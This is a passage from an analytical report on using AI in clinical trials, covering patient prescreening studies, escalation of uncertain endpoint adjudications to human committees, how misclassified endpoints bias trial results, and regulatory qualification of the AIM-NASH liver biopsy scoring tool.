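A similar difference in volume seems to explain RECTIFIER's advantage. Blood gives eligibility rates in the manual group of 21.7% for women and 21.6% for men, but only 12.7% for the whole group. These figures are consistent if the rates by sex count only the charts that staff managed to screen, about 1,300 of 2,234. The same calculation for the AI group gives nearly all of its 2,242 charts. Blood doesn't state the denominators, so this is an inference, but it would mean that both methods found about 21 or 22 eligible patients per 100 charts screened. Because the groups were random, the two methods probably missed similar shares of the eligible patients whose charts they screened, provided that few of the patients they accepted were ineligible. The figures don't show how large that share was, and it could be 5% or 40%.

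Other studies suggest that AI can miss many eligible patients. The 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* found a pooled sensitivity of 0.80 for identifying eligibility, so AI systems missed about one in five eligible patients on average. Sensitivity can also vary widely between trials. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* tested ChatGPT-4.0, now an old model, on 124 breast cancer cases and found sensitivities from 0% to 100% depending on the trial protocol. Physicians' results also varied, but at least one of them identified 18 of the 19 potential participants. An AI system's good performance on one protocol is therefore weak evidence that it will perform well on another.

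Even a low error rate among rejected patients can matter when few patients are eligible. Cleveland Clinic physicians reviewed a random sample of 200 of their AI system's 1,446 rejections and found two that were wrong. The hospital reports a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 99% of the rejections were right. If 1% of all 1,446 rejections were wrong, the system missed about 14 suitable patients, while investigators upheld 43 of its matches. It would then have found roughly three-quarters of the suitable patients. But with only two errors in the sample, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 50.

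### Research coordinators with and without AI

A second randomised comparison tested whether AI helps people read patient charts more accurately. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Emory University used the records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer and published the results in Nature Communications in February 2026. The system, made by Mendel.ai, extracted facts from each chart for research coordinators to use. It combined deep learning with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules, so the results may not carry over to current general-purpose language models.

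The registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2024), defined accuracy as the percentage of items in a chart that exactly matched a reference standard set by two or three clinicians. The clinicians did not know which method had produced the answers. The 2024 interim report, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, lists 13 items covering cancer type and stage, earlier treatment, biomarkers and response to treatment. At that point, two coordinators were reading the charts in blocks of 20, with or without AI annotations.

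The coordinators were right on 76% of items with AI and 71% without it, according to *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* by Ravi B. Parikh, one of the study's leaders. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) gives 76.1% and 71.5%. The 71.5% would normally round to 72%, not 71%, but both accounts put the gain at about five percentage points. If the final analysis used the same 13 items, the coordinators made about three errors per chart with AI and nearly four without it.

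The gain varied by item:

- **Biomarkers** improved most clearly, from 81% accuracy to 91%. These are measurable features of a tumour, such as a gene mutation, that often determine which drug a patient can receive.
- **Tumour staging**, which records how far the cancer has spread, also improved.
- **ECOG performance status** got worse with AI. This is a score from 0 to 4 for how well a patient manages daily activities.

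Parikh attributes the losses to automation bias, since coordinators did worse with AI on the items where the system was badly wrong. They also distrusted the system on some items where it was right, and were less accurate there than the AI alone.

Performance status may be hard to determine from a patient's notes because doctors often describe how the patient is coping without recording a score. The AI can suggest a score that looks more definite than the note it is based on. Many cancer trials exclude patients above a certain score, so in those trials a tool that raises average accuracy could still lead to worse decisions about individual patients. One remedy would be to show coordinators the AI's suggestions for biomarkers and staging but hide those for performance status.

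In the interim analysis of 74 charts, the AI alone was right on 63.5% of items, and the coordinators using it were right on 78.7%. By the formula for net gain in the first section, the coordinators must have corrected at least 42% of the AI's errors (15.2 of 36.5 percentage points), and more if they also changed some right answers to wrong ones. But without any AI, the coordinators were right on 76.7% of items, so most of the apparent correction was probably ordinary chart review.

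Parikh reports that reviewing a chart took about 37 minutes with or without AI. He suggests that coordinators using AI spent less time searching for information and more time checking the system's work, which he thinks may have kept them from relying on it too much. This is plausible, but the comparison did not test it. The interim analysis had found a median of 34.1 minutes with AI and 43.9 without. Clinical Trials Arena reported the company's claim of faster prescreening at the time, and *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* still cited a substantial time saving in 2026, but the final result does not support one.

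Other workflows have saved time. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a trial-matching system evaluated in 3,804 patients, where median screening time, including clinical review, fell from about 120 minutes to about 30. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of the 23,912 patient-trial pairs the system proposed for a held-out group. Checking a proposed match takes less work than reading a whole chart, and the time saved depends partly on how much of the chart the reviewer leaves unread. Sponsors should be wary of expecting both the accuracy gain from the Mendel.ai comparison and the speed of RECTIFIER, because the coordinators who became more accurate saved no time.

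Mendel.ai funded the comparison but had no role in its design, data collection or analysis, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. The comparison used historical charts, so the results do not show whether better extraction would increase enrolment.

### When the record does not contain the answer

Unlike a misread note, missing information cannot be fixed by more careful reading. TrialTriage emails the investigator when information is missing. Kenneth Kern designed it around seven criteria for a hypothetical early-phase trial in pancreatic cancer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts the seven facts from a patient's description, and fixed rules classify the patient. When the investigator replies, the model extracts any usable facts from the reply and the rules classify the patient again.

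Kern tested the classification on 90 invented patients, 30 written by each of three language models, with equal numbers who were eligible, not eligible and ambiguous. The final version classified all 90 correctly, and the 95% confidence interval allows for an error rate of up to 4%. That interval applies only to cases like these, which were two or three sentences long and written from the same seven criteria as the rules. Kern had also changed the rules after the system disagreed with the answer key in more than half the cases in one of the three test sets, because the rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". The perfect score therefore shows that the corrected rules work as Kern intended, and he presents the study as a proof of concept.

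Five experienced reviewers each classified 30 of the same cases and together made five errors in 150 decisions (3.3%). No reviewer turned away an eligible patient. Two accepted an 83-year-old although the age limit was 80, and one ruled out a patient whose bilirubin result was merely missing.

The email exchange was tested on a much smaller scale, with Kern playing the investigator for six ambiguous cases. He supplied the missing facts for four, which the system then classified as eligible. He gave unhelpful answers for the other two, which stayed ambiguous.

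If nobody answers, the system sends a second email after 24 hours. After another 24 hours it sends a final one, telling the investigator that it has dropped the case from automated screening and that someone must review it manually. The system then takes no further action. Kern did not test this path, because he answered every query within a day.

The follow-up is weak because it depends on the same investigator who has not answered two emails. A busy investigator may never arrange the manual review, and the patient would then be excluded without anyone having decided to exclude her. Patients may also start another treatment during a delay. Kern cites evidence that 20% of patients had done so before the trial team heard about them, when processing took 48 hours after a scan showed that a cancer was progressing. Kern plans to let the system send unanswered cases to a named second reviewer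 or coordinator, which seems necessary before a hospital relies on the system.

TrialTriage has one useful feature that RECTIFIER's workflow seems to have lacked. It sends the investigator a list of all the patients it has classified as not eligible, for her to approve. She could read that list properly with 30 patients, but with the 1,400 or so rejections at Cleveland Clinic she would almost certainly approve it unread. A hospital with that many would need to check a sample instead.

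### Which patients are more likely to be dropped

Winship Cancer Institute notes that prescreening errors tend to disproportionately affect under-represented groups, whose records may be fragmented, spread across several health systems or missing standard documentation. An AI system can repeat this pattern across many patients.

Database searches exclude some patients before the AI screens their records. The search for the RECTIFIER trial required a visit and a heart measurement within two years, and it kept only people who spoke English or Spanish. Cleveland Clinic's search required a diagnosis code related to amyloidosis, so it could not find anyone whose disease had gone undiagnosed. Such filters are more likely to exclude people who rarely see a doctor. The randomised comparison of RECTIFIER could not detect these exclusions because it included only patients who had already passed the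 database search.

In the trial, the researchers found no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex. Blood reports that 22.4% of White patients and 17.1% of Black patients in the AI group were eligible, compared with 21.6% and 14.3% in the manual group. For Hispanic patients, the rate was 18.3% with AI and 9.4% without. These figures give no sign that RECTIFIER treated these groups worse than staff did, and if anything, the Hispanic figures favor the tool. But the AI group had only 139 Black patients, so their true eligibility rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 24%. Eligibility rates also cannot show whether the tool missed a larger share of eligible patients in one group than in another, because the proportion who were eligible to begin with may differ between groups.

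AI could plausibly make recruitment fairer, because manual screening also overlooks people. At Cleveland Clinic, routine screening had identified 14 patients over 90 days. In one week, the AI system found 30 who were ready to recruit, 29 of them new. They included a higher proportion of Black patients and had fewer connections to heart failure specialists. Searching the whole record system can find patients whom a specialist would never have thought to refer. The numbers are small and come from one hospital group, but they are a reason to compare an AI tool with the screening it replaces as well as with perfect screening.

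How a system treats missing information probably matters more for fairness than its average accuracy. Under Cleveland Clinic's rules, a patient with one or two missing criteria went to an investigator, but a patient with three did not fit any of the match categories. Someone who had her scans and blood tests at another hospital could easily fall into that group. TrialTriage would send the investigator a query about her, but he might not have the results, which would leave the case unresolved. The Mendel.ai comparison provides little evidence about such patients because it required at least five documents per chart, which excluded those with the fewest documents.

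Wording can have a similar effect. Kern's rules failed on a common synonym that one language model used more than the others. If staff at a clinic serving mainly one community also used that synonym often, the tool could misclassify most of the clinic's patients while performing well everywhere else. Records in other languages may be a larger obstacle, since *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that developers have evaluated matching systems mainly on English-language records.

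Hospitals could make these exclusions easier to see by recording whether each patient failed a criterion or had too little information on record to assess it. Patients who failed because of a laboratory result may need no further attention, but those with missing results might qualify once staff call another hospital to get them. If a disproportionate number of the patients with missing results come from one clinic or community, staff could follow up on those patients first.

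## Sending uncertain endpoint cases to human adjudicators

In prescreening, AI lets staff search charts they would not have had time to read. Physicians usually review every suspected endpoint event already, so in adjudication AI would instead let them stop reviewing some. *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’* describes the work this could save in STREAM, a trial of stopping statins in older people. Under the trial's protocol, two adjudicators independently review each suspected cardiovascular event and every death without knowing the participant's treatment. If they disagree, one explains the choice to the other. If they still disagree, a third adjudicator reviews the file without seeing the earlier answers and makes the final decision.

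Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026) summarises a meeting of researchers, regulators and companies who considered human oversight necessary but thought people could not review every AI output at scale. One suggestion was to escalate uncertain outputs. Participants also placed AI that directly affects endpoint decisions in the highest of three risk categories, so it matters a great deal which endpoint cases are escalated.

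### When a case is worth a human review

Suppose the AI system attaches a confidence *p* to each answer, meaning its estimated probability of being right. An error costs the trial *C*, and a human review costs *R*. Accepting the answer then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. If reviewers never made mistakes, escalating the case would cost *R*, so the trial should escalate when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *R*

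If a review costs $300 (*R*) and an error costs $6,000 (*C*), both invented figures, *R* is 5% of *C*. The trial should then escalate any case with more than a 5% chance of error, meaning a confidence below 95%.

Reviewers do make mistakes. If they err at a rate *h*, escalation costs *R* + *h* × *C*, and the rule becomes

(1 − *p* − *h*) × *C* > *R*

The value of *h* is hard to measure, but INVESTED, a trial of two influenza vaccines in people with cardiovascular disease, offers a clue. Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*, report that the trial's committee reviewers agreed with each other on 94% of hospitalisations. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85. If two reviewers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

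(1 − *h*)² + *h*² = 0.94

This gives an *h* of about 3%. The true rate is probably higher, because a misleading file can lead both reviewers to the same mistake. A full committee with a tie-breaker should do somewhat better than one reviewer.

When *h* is 3%, the threshold in the example falls from 95% to 92%. But 3% is an average, and cases that are hard for an AI system are often hard for people too. Suppose a file lacks the patient's electrocardiogram, the system is 80% confident, and adjudicators get 18% of such files wrong. A review would reduce the chance of error by only 2 percentage points, which is not worth $300, though asking the hospital for the electrocardiogram probably is.

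The rule also treats all errors alike. A sponsor who worries more about false events than missed ones could set a higher threshold for accepting "event" than for accepting "no event".

### Turning confidence into decisions

The formula works only if the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. About 90% of answers with a score of 90% should be correct. If answers with a score of 95% are right only 85% of the time, a threshold of 92% lets through far more errors than the sponsor intended. Developers can check the scores against past committee decisions and adjust them.

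A sponsor can also escalate a fixed share of cases, such as the least certain 30%. The scores then only have to rank the cases roughly correctly. Escalating 30% sets the coverage at 70% and makes the committee's workload predictable, but it leaves more errors unreviewed if the files become harder during the trial.

Both methods account for the AI system's reliability but not the reviewer's. Learning to defer also trains the system on human decisions, so that it can estimate whether the person or the model is more likely to be right about each case. Such a system would itself decide the file without the electrocardiogram, because adjudicators do little better than the model there, but it might defer a file it had classified with 93% confidence if adjudicators almost never get that type of case wrong.

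Developers would struggle to use learning to defer for endpoints. They need cases whose correct answers don't come from the people whose errors they want to predict, but in adjudication the committee's decision usually defines the correct answer. The committee then appears never to err, and learning to defer becomes much the same as escalation by confidence. Comparing individual adjudicators' first votes with the committee's final decision would help, although the adjudicators may change between trials.

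Conformal prediction turns the model's single answer into a set of plausible answers. Developers take past cases that the model did not learn from and look up how much probability it gave to the correct answer in each. They then find the level that this probability reached in, say, 95% of those cases. For a new file, the set contains every answer whose probability reaches that level. If the set contains only "heart attack" or only "no heart attack", the system decides. If it contains both, a human decides. As long as new files resemble the past ones, about 95% of the sets will contain the correct answer. (Statisticians call this figure "coverage" too, but it is not the share of cases that the AI decides.)

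The 95% applies to all cases together, which a sponsor could easily miss. If 400 of 1,000 sets contain both answers, those 400 cannot be wrong, since one of the two answers must be true. All 50 wrong sets (5% of 1,000) are then among the 600 cases with a single answer, which the system decides alone, so its error rate there is 8.3%. A sponsor who wants 95% accuracy in the cases decided without human review has to measure accuracy in those cases.

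### Unfamiliar files

A confidence score reflects how a system performed on earlier files, so it can be badly wrong about a new kind of file. Suppose every hospital in the training data reported troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, in nanograms per litre, but a new hospital reports it in nanograms per millilitre. A result of 0.9 from the new hospital looks normal but equals 900 nanograms per litre, and the model may rule out a heart attack with high confidence. Conformal prediction does not protect against this error, because its guarantee depends on new files resembling old ones.

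Badrouchi lists handwritten, scanned and translated records as possible sources of bias in AI adjudication, and reports that the team's systems still had difficulty extracting troponin types and values. *The role of machine learning in clinical research* points out that trials often define the same endpoint differently, so a model may confidently apply an old definition to a new trial. Fu-LLM, the system for telephone follow-up calls, was more stable over time in its developers' tests than different versions of GPT-4, which suggests that a threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next.

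A model's accuracy can depend on the setting in which it is used. Cunningham and colleagues took a model developed in a single health system and applied it to 4,060 hospitalisations in INVESTED, a trial with 157 sites. It agreed with the committee on 87% of them. It found 94% of the 1,074 heart failure hospitalisations, but its specificity was only 84%. It wrongly counted about 480 other hospitalisations as heart failure, so nearly a third of the heart failure events it identified were false positives. After the researchers trained it further on half of the trial's hospitalisations, agreement on the rest rose to 93%. A new model trained only on INVESTED data did equally well, so the improvement seems to have come from the trial's own examples.

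A well-argued explanation cannot replace a reliable confidence score. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025), a study at the drug company Eli Lilly, used GPT-4, now an old model, to classify deaths as cardiovascular or not. GPT-4 agreed with expert decisions in only 68% of cases. A second language model then graded the written reasoning for 100 patients, giving average scores of 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency and 0.96 for following the committee's guidelines, but 0.31 for getting the timeline right. The first stage of the system had extracted only 71% of the relevant events from the records, so the reasoning could be consistent with an incomplete history. An adjudicator who read only these explanations would have had little reason to doubt them.

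Since low confidence does not reliably identify unfamiliar files, a sponsor also needs some rules that don't depend on confidence. For example, it could send the committee every file from a new country, language or document format until the AI system has a track record with such files, and randomly check the system's confident decisions.

### Auto-MACE and the cases nobody would see

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed figures on escalation in endpoint adjudication. The figures come from testing a system called Auto-MACE on PARADISE-MI, a trial that compared the drugs sacubitril/valsartan and ramipril in 5,661 patients whose heart attack had left them with a weakened heart or fluid in the lungs. In Auto-MACE, a language model, OpenAI's o1-mini, decides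 whether a file describes a cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke. A separate model that the team trained on past committee decisions sets the confidence level.

The first three rows of the table give the published results, apart from the totals. The last three rows are calculated from them and are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| | Deaths | Possible heart attacks | Possible strokes | Total |
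|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 455 | 659 | 167 | 1,281 |
| Confident decisions | 315 (69%) | 301 (46%) | 136 (81%) | 752 (59%) |
| Agreement with the committee when confident | 97% | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| Confident disagreements | 9 | 33 | 16 | 58 |
| Cases left for humans | 140 | 358 | 31 | 529 (41%) |
| Agreement when not confident | 61% | 65% | 66% | 64% |

The confidence level is clearly informative, since the system agreed with the committee in about 92% of the confident cases and 64% of the rest. If the committee had reviewed only the uncertain cases, its caseload would have fallen to 41% of the original, but nobody would have seen the 58 or so disagreements among the confident cases. More than half of those were possible heart attacks, even though the system had already left most possible heart attacks to humans.

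With the invented prices, the escalation rule justifies a review when the disagreement rate exceeds the reviewer's error rate by 5 points. Assuming a reviewer error rate of 3%, the confident decisions on deaths were good enough to accept on average, but those on heart attacks and strokes, with disagreement rates of 11% and 12%, needed review. A sponsor could therefore use a single system but set a stricter threshold for some endpoints than for others.

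An earlier system from an overlapping team looks less accurate than its headline figures suggest. In DELIVER, the heart failure trial, it agreed with the committee on 83% of 1,597 possible events by itself. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that agreement rose to 91% when humans decided the least certain 16%. Badrouchi's figure of 96% agreement in confident cases cannot cover all of the remaining 84%, because the combined agreement would then have been about 97%. It probably describes a smaller, more confident group. The review's figures imply that the system agreed with the committee on about 89% of the cases it kept, so an 84% cut in manual review seems to leave roughly 140 disagreements undetected, or about 11 in every 100 unreviewed cases rather than 4.

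### ADAPT-CEC, and why escalated cases always score as correct

In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) designed ADAPT-CEC to move between trials that define endpoints differently. They built it on heart attacks, strokes and heart failure events from one trial, ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, then adapted it to another, EUCLID, using only 20 suspected events for each endpoint. EUCLID compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel in people with narrowed leg arteries, and two of its endpoints, bleeding and cardiovascular death, were new to the system.

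| | Endpoints classified correctly | Non-endpoints classified correctly | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adjudication | Reference standard | Reference standard | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| ADAPT-CEC alone | 86.4% | 99.4% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| Humans decide the least certain 30% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 1.04 (0.94–1.15) |
| GPT-4.0 alone | 76.3% | 99.8% | 1.06 (0.95–1.19) |

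Vemulapalli and colleagues report 13,885 suspected events, but *Understanding Study Drug Discontinuation Through EUCLID* gives the same number for patients in the trial, so the figure probably counts patients. If so, the 99% results for non-endpoints are less impressive than they look, because most patients had no event to misclassify. NEJM Journal Watch reports that just under 11% of patients, or about 1,490, had a primary endpoint. On that basis, ADAPT-CEC alone would have missed about 200 of them and wrongly counted about 75 other patients. With human help, it would have missed about 65 and wrongly counted about 50.

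Results were weaker for individual endpoints than for the combined endpoint. With human help, the F1 score, which combines missed and false events into a single number, was 0.94 for cardiovascular death but only 0.80 for heart attack. A score of 0.80 means that for every 100 heart attacks that both methods counted, about 50 others were counted by only one method. The combined endpoint probably scored higher in part because a patient with two events still counts if the system misses one.

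The rise in accuracy from 86.4% to 95.6% overstates what the human reviewers contributed. The researchers treated the original human decision as the correct answer and used that same decision for every escalated case, so those cases were always counted as correct. Accuracy would have risen even if the system had escalated cases at random.

A random 30% of cases would contain about 30% of the missed endpoints, and correcting those would raise the result from 86.4% to about 90.5%. Selecting cases by confidence score therefore accounts for only the further rise to 95.6%. The next table applies the same calculation to the other two trials.

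| Trial | Share escalated | AI alone | Same share escalated at random | Least certain cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADISE-MI, all cases | 41% | 81% | 89% | 95% |
| DELIVER, all cases | 16% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
| EUCLID, endpoints only | 30% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 95.6% |

In each trial, selecting cases by confidence score beat random selection by 5 or 6 percentage points, a real gain and good evidence that confidence is a sensible basis for choosing cases. But between a third and just over half of each apparent improvement comes from how the researchers scored the escalated cases.

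Real adjudicators would get some of these cases wrong, but the analysis counts no human errors. At the 3% error rate estimated from INVESTED, single reviewers would make about 16 errors in the 529 escalated PARADISE-MI cases, and more if uncertain files are also harder for people.

Some of the AI system's apparent errors will be the committee's. In a 2019 study from outside trials, *Extracting Clinical Features From Dictated Ambulatory Consult Notes*, an expert examined 138 disagreements between a language-processing tool and human chart reviewers. The expert sided with the tool in 71 cases and the reviewers in 63, and found both wrong in 4. Extracting facts from clinic notes is different from adjudicating endpoints, so the proportion may well differ in trials. Still, the committee could have been wrong in some of the 58 confident disagreements in PARADISE-MI.

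A second committee can help resolve disagreements between an AI system and the first committee. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* describes how, in this diabetes drug trial, a new committee re-examined all the cardiovascular events the first had rejected, but only a random sample of about 10% of those it had confirmed. For an AI study, it would make more sense to send the second committee every case on which the system and the first committee disagreed, plus a sample of those on which they agreed, without revealing either decision.

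### How misclassified endpoints change a trial's result

A hypothetical trial has 5,000 participants in each group. The true risk of a heart attack is 10% in the comparison group and 8% in the treatment group, so the risk ratio is 0.80. An AI classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 in both groups. Each observed risk consists of the true events it finds and the false ones it adds:

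- **Comparison group:** 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9%
- **Treatment group:** 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 8.1%

The total number of events is almost unchanged, at 901 instead of 900, because the 90 missed events and the 91 false ones nearly cancel out. A sponsor who checked only the totals would see nothing wrong. But the risk ratio has risen from 0.80 to 0.82, and the difference between the groups has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.8 percentage points. The trial would need about 26% more participants to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

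Specificity here is measured across all participants, most of whom never have a suspected event, so it is much higher than the specificity among suspected events alone, such as the 84% in INVESTED.

These numbers suggest that the invented price of $6,000 per error was far too low. Major cardiovascular trials cost more than $35,000 per participant on average, according to the American College of Cardiology's feature *AI and The Changing Landscape of Clinical Trials* (2026). At that price, the extra 2,600 participants would cost about $91 million, or $500,000 for each of the 181 errors. Even if an additional participant cost a tenth of the average, an error would cost about $50,000. At that cost, a $300 review is worthwhile for almost any case in which the adjudicators are more reliable than the AI system, and the threshold in the example rises from 92% to about 96%. Saving the committee's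 fees is therefore a poor reason to accept extra errors in an expensive trial, although a shortage of qualified adjudicators or the need for a quick result is a better one.

The trials described above would probably have reached the same conclusions with AI adjudication. The hazard ratio in PARADISE-MI was 0.91 with Auto-MACE and 0.90 with the committee, and in DELIVER it was 0.76 and 0.77 respectively. This is reassuring for sponsors, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Errors that are equally common in both groups pull a hazard ratio towards 1, so they would have changed the results of PARADISE-MI and EUCLID little, because the ratios there were already close to 1. DELIVER is a better test because its drug had a clear effect.

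Hazard ratios can also match when many individual decisions differ. GPT-4.0 missed almost a quarter of EUCLID's endpoints, yet its hazard ratio differed from the committee's by only 0.04. Human decisions show a similar pattern. Committees in heart failure trials confirmed a smaller share of heart failure hospitalisations than of cardiovascular deaths, but *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* concludes that central adjudication did not alter the estimated treatment effects.

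Small shifts can matter when a trial has to meet a fixed limit. Suppose EUCLID had aimed to show that ticagrelor was at most 15% worse than clopidogrel. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.13 with human adjudication and 1.19 with GPT-4.0, so ticagrelor would have met the limit only with human adjudication.

### Errors that follow the treatment

Suppose the drug does nothing and the true risk of a heart attack is 10% in both groups of the hypothetical trial. The classifier's sensitivity is 0.90 in the comparison group but 0.80 in the treatment group, perhaps because the drug changes a symptom or laboratory value that the classifier relies on. The observed risks are then 9.9% and 8.9%, so the drug appears to reduce heart attacks by 10%. With 10,000 participants in each group, about two in three such trials would show a statistically significant benefit. A larger trial would be more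 likely to show this false benefit, because adding participants reduces random error but not systematic error.

Such errors can arise even if the file doesn't name the treatment. Ticagrelor can cause breathlessness, which is also a symptom of heart failure. A model that gives this symptom too much weight would overcount heart failure admissions in the ticagrelor group. Physicians could make the same mistake, but a model would repeat it in every similar file.

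A model might also identify the treatment from several weak clues, such as a side effect, a changed dose and an extra blood test. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* raises the possibility that AI with access to large volumes of data could unblind a trial. A sponsor could test for this by training a separate model to guess the treatment from redacted files of a completed trial. If that model does clearly better than chance, the redaction is inadequate or the drug leaves traces that redaction cannot remove.

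Escalation can also create a difference between the groups. If a side effect makes files from the treatment group harder to interpret, the AI system will escalate more of them, and humans will correct more of the errors in that group than in the other. An independent statistician who knows the treatment codes could compare escalation rates between the groups during the trial. Comparing the groups' missed and false events in a sample that humans have fully reviewed would be more informative than comparing hazard ratios.

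### From completed trials to live ones

The tests of Auto-MACE, ADAPT-CEC and the INVESTED and DELIVER systems were all retrospective. The committees had already decided every case, and no trial result depended on the AI. Vemulapalli and colleagues call for prospective studies, and ACC describes automated adjudication as a proof of concept, although it quotes a Stanford cardiologist who expects the practice to be standard by 2030. In a live trial, files would arrive incomplete and in batches, and adjudicators would review difficult cases with no easy ones in between. The retrospective tests cannot show how well people would work under those conditions.

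AROMI, a trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks, adjudicates some events automatically from registries and databases, without AI. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* reports that the endpoint committee accepted this for events with extensive documentation and confirms at least 10% of the automatic decisions. The protocol thus selects cases by the quality of the evidence, which is easier to inspect than a model's confidence. An AI system could likewise decide only the files that contain all the required documents.

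Humans can also check what the AI finds. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, studied this in a trial with 2,512 patients, whose outcome was a documented conversation about the patient's goals of care. Software screened the records, and people then made the final judgement. This procedure found 92.6% of the outcomes with little loss of statistical power and took much less staff time. Human checking removes false positives, so the remaining errors are mainly missed outcomes, which are less harmful if they are equally common in both groups.

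The strongest prospective evidence that AI scores can be used to decide which cases get more human review comes from outside clinical-trial adjudication. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to standard or AI-supported reading of their mammograms. In standard reading, two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms. In the AI group, a system scored the mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists in the AI group could see the score and the system's marks on suspicious areas.

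AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and required 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which are found after a negative result and before the next screening, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for AI-supported reading being no worse.

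MASAI supports a cautious version of escalation, in which a low score reduces the number of human readers from two to one. Auto-MACE and ADAPT-CEC would reduce it to zero. A trial could follow MASAI by having one adjudicator review the confident cases and two review the others, which would still save much of the work. MASAI also had evidence of missed cases that did not depend on the original readers, from interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). A heart attack that an AI system wrongly rejects may never be discovered this way, so an endpoint trial would have to look for missed events deliberately.

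## Accepting or rejecting AI scores: the liver biopsy tool

Escalation restricts which cases a human sees. With AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores liver biopsies for drug trials, a pathologist looks at every biopsy, but a rule limits which of the tool's scores she can change. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the rule and the tests behind it. EMA has also published the developer's answers to its questions.

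The tool is for trials of treatments for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis (severe scarring), liver cancer or death. Specialists called the disease NASH until 2023, hence the "NASH" in the tool's name. Its developer, PathAI (2025), now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist.

### Four scores from one biopsy

Pathologists judge four features of the liver tissue:

- **Steatosis**, or fat in the liver cells, from 0 to 3
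- **Lobular inflammation**, from 0 to 3
- **Ballooning**, or swollen liver cells, from 0 to 2
- **Fibrosis**, or scarring, from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (cirrhosis)

The scores for steatosis, lobular inflammation and ballooning add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. A typical trial admits patients who have an activity score of at least 4, with at least one point for each feature, and fibrosis of stage 2 or 3. The same scores later determine whether the drug worked. The two main endpoints at 52 weeks in the phase 3 trial of resmetirom were resolution of the disease with no worsening of fibrosis, and an improvement in fibrosis of at least one stage with no worsening of the activity score. Resolution means no ballooning and an inflammation score of 0 or 1.

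Pathologists often disagree about these scores. In one of the validation studies, pairs of pathologists reading the same slides without AI gave the same score for steatosis 70% of the time, for fibrosis 62%, for ballooning 56% and for inflammation 45%. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) cites a study in which experts marked about 100 possible ballooned cells on one image and agreed unanimously on only one. Many trials therefore use a panel in which two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settles disagreements.

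A laboratory scans two slides from the biopsy, one of them stained to show scar tissue, and AIM-NASH scores them in two stages. One group of neural networks labels each pixel, for example as fat, inflammation or scarring. A second group turns the resulting map into the four scores. PathAI trained this second group on scores from ten pathologists. The model also learned how far each pathologist tended to score high or low, and the tool leaves those tendencies out when it scores new biopsies. The pathologist sees the scores next to the slide image and can switch on coloured overlays that mark where the tool found each feature.

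### What the regulators expect of the pathologist

The EMA's scientific committee adopted its opinion qualifying AIM-NASH in February 2025. Qualification means that a regulator accepts a tool for a defined context of use, so sponsors need not justify it from scratch in each trial. The EMA accepts AIM-NASH in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, both for enrolling patients and for evaluating endpoints, as an aid that lets a single central pathologist do the work of a panel. The pathologist confirms that the sample can be assessed, looks for signs of other disease, and takes "an active role" by accepting or rejecting each score.

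In December 2025, the tool became the first AI drug development tool qualified by the FDA (2025). Companies can now use it in any MASH drug programme (pharmaphorum, *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*). According to the FDA announcement, pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation" and review both the slide image and the tool's output before they accept or reject its scores.

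Both agencies require a pathologist to look at every case. The FDA's wording is stronger on responsibility, but its announcement does not specify how large a disagreement has to be before she can reject a score. The EMA's opinion does set a threshold, and under its procedure she may have to sign a score she would not have given. In that case, it is hard to call her fully responsible for the interpretation.

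The agencies also describe the evidence differently. According to the FDA, pathologists using the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The EMA says in its public summary that readings by one pathologist using the tool vary less than the consensus of three pathologists. Both can be true, because scores can be more consistent without being more accurate.

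### A one-point difference counts as acceptance

The procedure has four steps:

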